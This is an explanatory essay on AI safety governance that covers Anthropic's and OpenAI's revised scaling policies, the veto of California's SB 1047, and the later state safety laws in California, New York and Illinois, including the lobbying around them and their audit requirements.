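The change on pausing attracted the most attention. Under Anthropic's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its safeguards fell behind. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model either when it has a clear lead over every competitor or when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show their own models are safe, in which case it must match them.

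Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is roughly doubling the normal rate of progress. The ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon would not alone qualify a model. For models with that ability, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which it expects to be enough. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that is a very weak commitment.

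In 2023, ARC Evals had already suggested that a company might keep scaling if its rivals were creating unacceptable danger and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder exception. If OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

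Anthropic went further than either of these by making its strictest measures conditional from the start, but it kept some of the candour that ARC Evals had asked for. If the risk from AI across the industry is high and the company justifies going ahead partly by what rivals are doing, its published risk report must say how it compared itself with them and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve it.

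### The companies' reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved vague in practice. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for future models were beyond what any one company could achieve. The research organisation RAND had judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

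An argument about competition underlies these. If one careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research at the frontier. The argument is serious, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, acknowledges that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, "and Anthropic is responsible for that". The company had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

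A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed that this was only an impression. The critic argued that the policy could have said so if the commitment had always depended on other companies, so the switch to a conditional commitment was "massive". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered every developer's safety commitments worthless.

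The critics have the stronger case on the wording. In its 2024 changelog, Anthropic referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. But Anthropic is right that the policy always allowed for revision. Because the company could cancel a pause when it became expensive, the commitment was always worth less than its admirers thought.

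The new policy adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. No model met that condition in February 2026, so the policy did not require any outside review at first.

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework was less contentious. The company dropped persuasion from the framework because it thought the problem needed solutions from society at large, and because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. That definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for wider solutions did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote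 its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new text clearly better than the old one, particularly on models that might misbehave inside the company. But it complained that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

Revisions can also tighten a policy. After Astra and the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under the 2025 framework, most of the safeguards applied at release. OpenAI was still turning the new idea into a framework at the time, so it was not yet a rule.

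### From company policy to legal duty

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all adopted the central practice of responsible scaling policies: they call for developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary policies "helped to inform" these rules, and counts this among its own policy's successes. On this reading, early adoption made the laws possible. ARC Evals had hoped for this in 2023, when it described voluntary policies as practice for later regulation that would provide tested methods and experienced staff.

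By the time California's legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks, so none of them could easily argue that writing one was impractical. But the same fact also supports the reading that the law merely required what the developers already did.

Anthropic had backed SB 53 partly to hold rivals to their safety commitments, but later events suggest that the law falls short of this. It took effect in January 2026, and the following month Anthropic abandoned its own unconditional commitment to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because it requires companies to publish a framework but lets them decide how demanding to make it, including whether to promise a pause.

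Anthropic and OpenAI now each keep one document for their legal duties and another for practices that go further. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match the Californian and European rules. It still uses its Preparedness Framework for cases where its practices, in the words of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, "go beyond current legal requirements". The law will not necessarily stop a developer from dropping one of those extra practices.

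Laws have also begun to influence company policies. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself on, an approach it says it borrowed from the transparency laws it had been promoting. Those laws were modest, and an earlier company policy had helped shape them.

The two readings are compatible, since a rule that requires little change is easier to pass. Almost a year after SB 53 passed, OpenAI's policy chief called for binding federal standards, arguing that frontier laboratories still "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

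## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed?

A year before California's legislature passed SB 53, it passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, follow it, pay an outside auditor to check it every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

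### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered new versions of such a model if the further training cost more than $10 million. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These harms also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person.

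A developer's duties depended on the stage a model had reached:

- Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests, the safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
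- Every year from 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor and publish the report, with redactions. A senior executive also had to sign a statement of compliance for the state's attorney general.
- After a safety incident, it had 72 hours to tell the attorney general.

The shutdown duty applied only to model copies that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have needed a way to switch off copies that other people had already downloaded.

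The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Civil penalties applied only if the violation caused injury, death, theft or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that meant about $10 million and then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to order a company to comply before any harm occurred.

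The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that developers would be liable for "any potential harm" from models that others built on theirs. This was an exaggeration, because the bill's central duty was to take reasonable care. In judging that care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it.

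The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and begun planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, largely in response to Anthropic. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) had written to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised support if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, but said it "may or may not support the bill" if the legislature made only some of them.

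Anthropic mainly objected that the state would be judging safety plans before anyone knew what a good one looked like. Anthropic's own responsible scaling policy had taken months to draft, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic wanted companies to write their own plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

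The committee passed an amended bill on 15 August. Anthropic had got many of its larger requests, at least in part:

| Anthropic's request | The final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator | Abolished, but another agency and a new board took over some of its powers |
| Limit enforcement before any harm has happened | Penalties limited to actual harm or imminent threats; court orders still possible earlier |
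| Make the quality of a company's safety plan count when judging its care | Included |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and AI models | Removed |
| Remove identity checks on cloud customers | Kept |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections and leave out contractors | Broad protections kept, contractors included |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours kept |

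The amended bill also required developers only to take reasonable care, rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credits Anthropic with the change that stopped the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred.

The amendments won over few opponents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI called them "more about optics than substance" and still opposed the bill. A week earlier, Kevin McKinley, a Meta policy manager, had called the bill "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". The California Chamber of Commerce said no amount of fine-tuning would help. OpenAI, Google and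 Meta all stayed opposed, and the weakened bill gained the qualified support of only one developer.

### The developers' positions

Anthropic (2024) expressed support for SB 1047 in a letter from Dario Amodei to Newsom on 21 August, but did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. The company believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". It liked the requirement that companies adopt a safety plan and be honest about it. It still worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and about how the state would regulate auditors.

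In the same letter, Anthropic described the required safety plans as "flexible policies" whose details were up to each company. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That criticism fits the original SB 1047 better than the version Newsom vetoed.

OpenAI also wrote on 21 August, opposing the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" (OpenAI, 2024). Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon objected to state agencies handling national security risks, he did not call any of the safety duties unworkable. One of the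 federal efforts Kwon cited as progress was Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked five months later.

Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and discourage companies from releasing models openly. Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Both quotations come from The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), though a Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta.

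Trade associations repeated these objections. On 28 August the Chamber of Progress and groups including NetChoice and TechFreedom asked Newsom to veto the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce cited the voluntary White House pledges of 2023 as a reason to prefer a national approach. Critics of such pledges had feared they would be used this way. According to LAist, Wiener instead used the pledges to support the bill, presenting it as a way to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised.

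Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that Elon Musk supported the bill but called it a "tough call". Most accounts name only Musk, though some supporters count this as an endorsement by xAI. He was an awkward ally because he had once called Wiener an "utter scumbag", according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024).

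### Investors, politicians, researchers and the public

Investors fought the bill at least as hard as the developers did. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that its vague language could "kill California tech". They also claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this because the perjury provision behind the claim applied to lying about a model's design or testing. The August amendments removed that provision. The $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all start-ups. Opponents had a better argument that the bill could hurt start-ups indirectly, because many build on free models, and a company like Meta might stop releasing them if it feared liability for what others did with them.

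Several prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Eight House members from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August, asking him to veto it if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two of the eight, reviewed the amended text and wrote again on 19 August. They welcomed its reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, but argued that the science of testing AI models was too immature to support such a restrictive law. They added that people in California could still download a dangerous model released in another state.

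AI researchers disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technology behind today's models, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, also opposed it and predicted that if it passed, open models from abroad, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year.

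Some people who had worked for the developers wanted more regulation than the companies did. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of "recklessly racing" ahead, supported the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. In June he and more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called for stronger protections, and soon afterwards an Assembly committee recommended expanding that part of the bill.

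The bill polled well. Fortune (2024) reported a YouGov survey in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported it. Californians backed it by 62% to 25% in another poll, with wording agreed on by supporters and opponents, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Most respondents had probably never read the bill, so these figures reflect public attitudes to AI regulation more than views on SB 1047's details. Most organised interests that took a position opposed the bill. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* counted more than 150 opponents, over three times the number of supporters.

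### How the legislature voted

The Senate first passed the bill in May, 32 to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day, 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become weaker. These totals come from the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*; Wiener's office announced slightly different ones at the time.

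Reports disagree on how easily SB 1047 passed. Michigan Public (2024) wrote that legislators "overwhelmingly" approved it, while ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reported that it narrowly passed the Assembly. Both descriptions are understandable, because the first Assembly count that day was 41 to 9, according to The American Prospect, and 41 is the smallest possible majority in an 80-seat chamber. Seven more votes in favour came later.

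By then the legislators had heard nearly all the arguments that Newsom would hear. The developers had lobbied both chambers, but both passed the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo had addressed their second letter to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, but he voted for the bill, according to the roll call published by FastDemocracy.

Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. In its final votes, the bill had received enough support in the Senate but was six votes short in the Assembly.

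### Newsom's objection to regulating by size

Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used that system for something risky.

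The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument five weeks earlier, calling the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". Newsom may not have taken the argument from the Chamber, since critics had been debating the threshold for months.

Supporters found his first complaint baffling. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, pointed out that opponents had demanded assurances that small developers would be exempt. Hardly anyone had been asking for a law that also covered small models, and the veto left large models unregulated as well. Wiener said the companies would face "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

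In response to the second complaint, supporters argued that regulating uses would not stop the harms they feared most. A terrorist who adapts a model to help make a weapon will not obey a rule about permitted uses, so they said the law has to apply to the company that trains the model. Mowshowitz made much the same argument after the veto.

This reply is strong on catastrophic misuse, but Newsom had identified a real limit in the bill. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but the $100 million minimum training cost was set in the statute and would have changed only with inflation. The agency therefore could not have extended the bill to a model that cost less to train, however dangerous it was.

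Newsom may have objected more to how much SB 1047 demanded of developers than to its focus on large models. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies to developers of the largest models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes that bill's approach as "very light-touch". This would fit a warning he gave at an AI symposium in May 2024, before Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI sent the letters quoted above. He said that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object".

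### Lobbying, party pressure and ambition

Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsoring organisations, blamed the tech industry's "enduring power and influence" for the veto. The industry had access to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that more than half a dozen tech executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall election, including Ron Conway, an investor who opposed SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, another opponent, hired a lobbying firm led by Jason Kinney, an associate of Newsom's, according to Consumer Watchdog. The lobbying firm said it kept Kinney's work for Newsom separate from its client work.

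These connections show an opportunity to influence Newsom, but not that anyone succeeded. The lobbying figures are also weak evidence, because the nearly $800,000 that Meta and Google spent in California in the first half of 2024 covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047. Newsom's record on tech regulation is mixed. That same year he signed a law restricting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, but he also twice vetoed bills that would have required human operators in heavy driverless trucks.

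Newsom made clear that persuasion mattered. Days before the veto, he called SB 1047 the sort of bill where "it depends on who the last person on the call was", without naming that person.

Pressure from national Democrats is a plausible separate cause of the veto. In the Guardian article *Californians want controls on AI*, Lovely (2024) judged Pelosi's statement the probable "death knell" for the bill. Lovely also reported that three of the House members who asked for a veto had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry, with Google their largest donor. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the members' letter. The donations don't prove that the members were insincere, and Lofgren and Eshoo gave detailed reasons for their position.

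Still, the industry and the politicians are hard to treat as independent influences because they relied so heavily on each other. The House members and Pelosi cited an article by Li, who had founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI then cited Lofgren and Pelosi in its letter of opposition. By the time Newsom had to decide, he had heard the same few arguments from several sources, which may have looked like a broad consensus.

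Some observers also suggested that Newsom vetoed the bill to advance his career. KQED raised his presidential ambitions as a possible motive, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued for this more bluntly. This is the weakest of the explanations, because an ambitious governor who followed the polls had good reason to sign. Ambition favours a veto only if he cared more about donors and party leaders than about voters, and in that case it mostly restates the other two explanations.

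Of these motives, I think the public record best supports a general reluctance to burden the industry. Newsom expressed that reluctance months before the veto and acted on it again when he chose a lighter law. Industry pressure may have strengthened his reluctance, or he may have needed no pressure to veto the bill.

### Is the veto evidence that developers decide?

Qualified support from one developer was not enough to make SB 1047 law. The veto can't be attributed with confidence to the other developers' opposition, because Newsom had his own doubts, investors campaigned against the bill, and the House Democrats also opposed it. No public document shows what he would have done if OpenAI, Google and Meta had stayed neutral.

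It's also unclear whether Newsom would have accepted a different version. When he vetoed the second driverless-truck bill, he said he had offered amendments that the other side did not accept. His veto message on SB 1047 mentions no such offer.

The legislature's votes are evidence against the stronger claim that developers can stop any safety rule they dislike. Developers failed to stop this bill in either chamber, and a governor with different views could have signed it. The case also shows little about how much a developer's endorsement helps, because no developer endorsed the bill. Anthropic came closest, with a letter that listed the bill's advantages and drawbacks and left the decision to Newsom.

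## Why did later state safety laws pass?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. Four more state AI safety laws followed: New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Developers were friendlier to these laws than they had been to SB 1047, but the laws also required less of them. SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release a dangerous model, and none of the five laws does that.

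### SB 53 and the governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what a better law should contain. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In their June 2025 report, they took no position on any bill but favoured openness about safety practices, whistleblower protections, a system for reporting incidents, and outside checks on companies' claims about themselves.

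SB 53 follows much of this advice. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, but imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

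Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. According to the signing announcement from the Governor of California (2025), the law protects whistleblowers and lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and a state department will recommend updates every year.

The legislature had scaled back the bill considerably by then. It had lowered the maximum penalty, left contractors out of the whistleblower protections, and removed a third-party audit requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the earlier text would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety protocol. The auditor could have seen any material reasonably necessary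 for the job, and the results would have gone to the attorney general.

Under another late change, a company whose model weights are stolen has to tell the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, according to San Francisco Public Press. This makes the rule much less useful as a warning, because the state should ideally learn that a dangerous model has been stolen before anyone uses it.

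It isn't clear who asked for these cuts. Tech lobbyists had complained to Senator Wiener, the bill's author, about the early versions, but he did not respond to a public-records request for his office's contacts with the industry. Officials in the legislature declined to release the documents, which state law allows them to withhold.

Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) offers another explanation, that Wiener tailored the bill to win over Newsom. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a governor worried about burdening the industry would have wanted many of the same cuts as the industry itself. But following the expert report cannot explain why Wiener's bill lost the audit. When Newsom signed SB 813 a year later, Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote that bill, called independent evaluation one of the panel's "primary recommendations" (Office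 of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

Anthropic endorsed the amended SB 53 four days before the Assembly voted on it. The company had also spent $200,000 lobbying on the bill. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 to 7, a wider margin than SB 1047's.

### Did OpenAI support SB 53?

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But its position looked rather different when SB 53 was before the legislature.

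On 11 August 2025, a month before the final votes, OpenAI's *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The proposal would therefore have let OpenAI meet California's requirements without doing anything new for the state.

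The letter did not mention SB 53 by name, so it was not formal opposition to the bill, but its language was unusual for a company that supports a bill. It warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for delaying construction. It also compared state AI rules to a hypothetical California law that held back aerospace companies during the Space Race.

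Reports from the period treat OpenAI as an opponent of the bill. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) says the signing ended a lobbying battle with companies including OpenAI and Meta. San Francisco Public Press calls Anthropic the only major AI company that publicly supported the bill.

Lehane's later claim that OpenAI "has supported" the law suggests that the company helped it to pass, and the letter is evidence against that. More charitably, OpenAI could reasonably have preferred the final law to the earlier drafts and supported it from then on. The final law lets developers comply through a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, which partly meets OpenAI's earlier request.

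### The two versions of New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores in New York's Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in its Senate wrote a stricter bill than SB 53, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in favour, and 84% of New Yorkers backed it in polls.

Governor Hochul then had until the end of the year to act. On 9 December she sent the sponsors a "redline", a copy of the bill marked with her changes. Dayen, who spoke to people who had seen it, reports that she had replaced the entire text with something close to California's law. The sponsors had ten days to negotiate.

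The final deal was a little stricter than Hochul's redline, which gave companies 15 days to report incidents and capped the penalty for any violation at $1 million. The deal restored the original 72-hour deadline and allowed penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, on the understanding that the legislature would replace it in the new year.

| | Text passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
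|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing dangerous models | Forbidden if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Safety document | A protocol with specified safeguards | A framework describing the company's approach |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Mainly events that have already done harm |
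| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The loss of the release ban matters most. The June text would have barred a company from releasing a model if it found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The amended law requires the company to describe how it handles such risks but lets it decide whether to release the model.

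The change to incident reporting is easier to overlook because the 72-hour deadline stayed the same. Gounardes had deliberately required companies to report stolen model weights even if no one had yet been harmed, to avoid what he saw as a loophole in California's law. The amendment introduced the same loophole, although companies must still report some dangers in advance, only when they judge that the event could cause a catastrophe on the scale the law specifies.

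Hochul gave consistency as her reason for following California. In a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (2026), she said the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on the Californian model and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise.

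Consistency is a sensible aim, since a developer would rather write one safety framework than three. It explains the shared definitions reasonably well, but not the 90% cut in penalties, because a company can follow the same rules in two states that punish violations differently. New York's final penalties did differ from California's.

The industry also wanted the RAISE Act to look more like SB 53, as a representative of the trade group Tech:NYC told the New York Times. California legislators unintentionally helped weaken New York's law, because their compromise became the most that Hochul would accept.

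### Does New York require an audit?

Published accounts of the RAISE Act disagree about whether it requires an independent audit. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists an annual third-party audit among the requirements. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law does not require one.

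The two were describing different texts. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote mainly about the bill Hochul signed in December and noted that a replacement was coming. That replacement, S.8828, is now law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, published after New York amended its act, states that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

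It is less certain when the audit requirement was removed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed the requirement, which was then "quietly stripped" during negotiations with heavy industry influence. Yet neither Dayen's description of the redline nor San Francisco Public Press's list of the amendment's main changes mentions removing an audit requirement, an obvious change to include. The legislature may have dropped it before the June vote, in which case Hochul's negotiations did not cause its removal.

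### Leading the Future's campaign in New York

Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025, while the RAISE Act awaited Hochul's decision. In late November Wired reported that the super PAC was working to defeat Bores's campaign for Congress. Its first advertisement against him accused him of writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators" and would cost New York jobs.

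The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also supported, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and sent New Yorkers text messages against the RAISE Act in the weeks before Hochul's decision. Gounardes said that he and his colleagues "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" while they negotiated the amendment.

These efforts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that it had supported the RAISE Act. Even if Brockman acted only for himself, as OpenAI maintains, a legislator considering a similar bill would have noticed that an OpenAI executive was helping to fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's author.

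The campaign's effect on the law is harder to judge. The first advertisement against Bores came out in the same week as Hochul's redline, so it can't have prompted the rewrite, though the super PAC had been threatening him for some time. The super PAC wasn't targeting Hochul either, and San Francisco Public Press reports that it donated to her re-election campaign.

Hochul took money from both supporters and opponents of the bill. Ron Conway, an investor who backed Leading the Future, helped raise funds for her, as did the president of Tech:NYC. Bores had co-hosted an event on 3 October that raised nearly $250,000 for her campaign, attended by prominent AI experts and engineers who wanted her to sign. Dayen's sources suggested that she had left the bill on her desk for months to collect as much as possible from each camp. If they're right, the donations led her to sign the bill, as its supporters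 wanted, but with most of the text its opponents wanted.

The sponsors' weak bargaining position probably mattered more than the advertisements. Hochul could veto the bill at the end of the year, so Bores and Gounardes had to choose between a weaker law and possibly no law. Gounardes called the outcome a pragmatic compromise and said he would try to restore what they had lost.

### Illinois adds an audit

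Illinois went further than either state. The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill while it was before the legislature. The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

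Most of SB 315 will be familiar to a company that already complies with SB 53. Both have the same computing and revenue thresholds, idea of catastrophic risk, and duty to publish a framework. SB 315 takes its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its penalties of $1 million and $3 million from New York. Its whistleblower rules are stronger than California's. A large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel and give employees who use it monthly updates on their complaints.

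The main addition is the audit. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, from 1 January 2028 each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. If the company has departed from the rules, the report must explain how and recommend improvements.

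Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The penalties for failing to commission an audit are the same as for other violations.

Legislators also protected the audit requirement against a weaker federal rule. Illinois, like California and New York, can let companies comply by following an equivalent federal standard. But Illinois will accept one only if it requires third-party audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

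The audit has much the same weakness as the one in the White House accord. It checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the model is safe or the safeguards are good enough. NYU's centre points out that several developers fill their frameworks with phrases like "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can check because they commit the company to nothing. The audit may therefore give companies a reason to make fewer specific commitments.

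Even so, I think the audit is a real improvement on the earlier state laws. Without an audit, the public and the attorney general rely largely on the company and on whistleblowers to learn whether the company follows its own rules.

### Why did the audit survive there?

Before Illinois acted, other states had considered an audit requirement several times, and California had rejected it twice, once by veto and once by amendment.

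| Bill | Audit in an earlier text | Audit in the final law | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Every year from 2026 | None, because Newsom vetoed the bill | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic gave qualified support |
| SB 53, California | Every year, with results sent to the attorney general | None | Anthropic endorsed the amended bill |
| RAISE Act, New York | Every year | None | OpenAI later said that it had supported the law |
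| SB 315, Illinois | Every year from 2028 | The same | OpenAI and Anthropic supported |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Voluntary certification, in SB 813's first text | Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one | OpenAI and Anthropic supported |

Audit requirements seem to become law when leading developers stop resisting them. Illinois was the only state to enact a compulsory audit, and the only one where OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a bill that contained one. Their support also made it difficult for trade associations to argue that audits were unworkable, because two of the companies that would have to undergo them were asking for the law.

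But Illinois also differed from the other states in several ways. The most important is probably the date. Between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, AI models became much more capable, and the developers changed their minds about how much regulation they needed.

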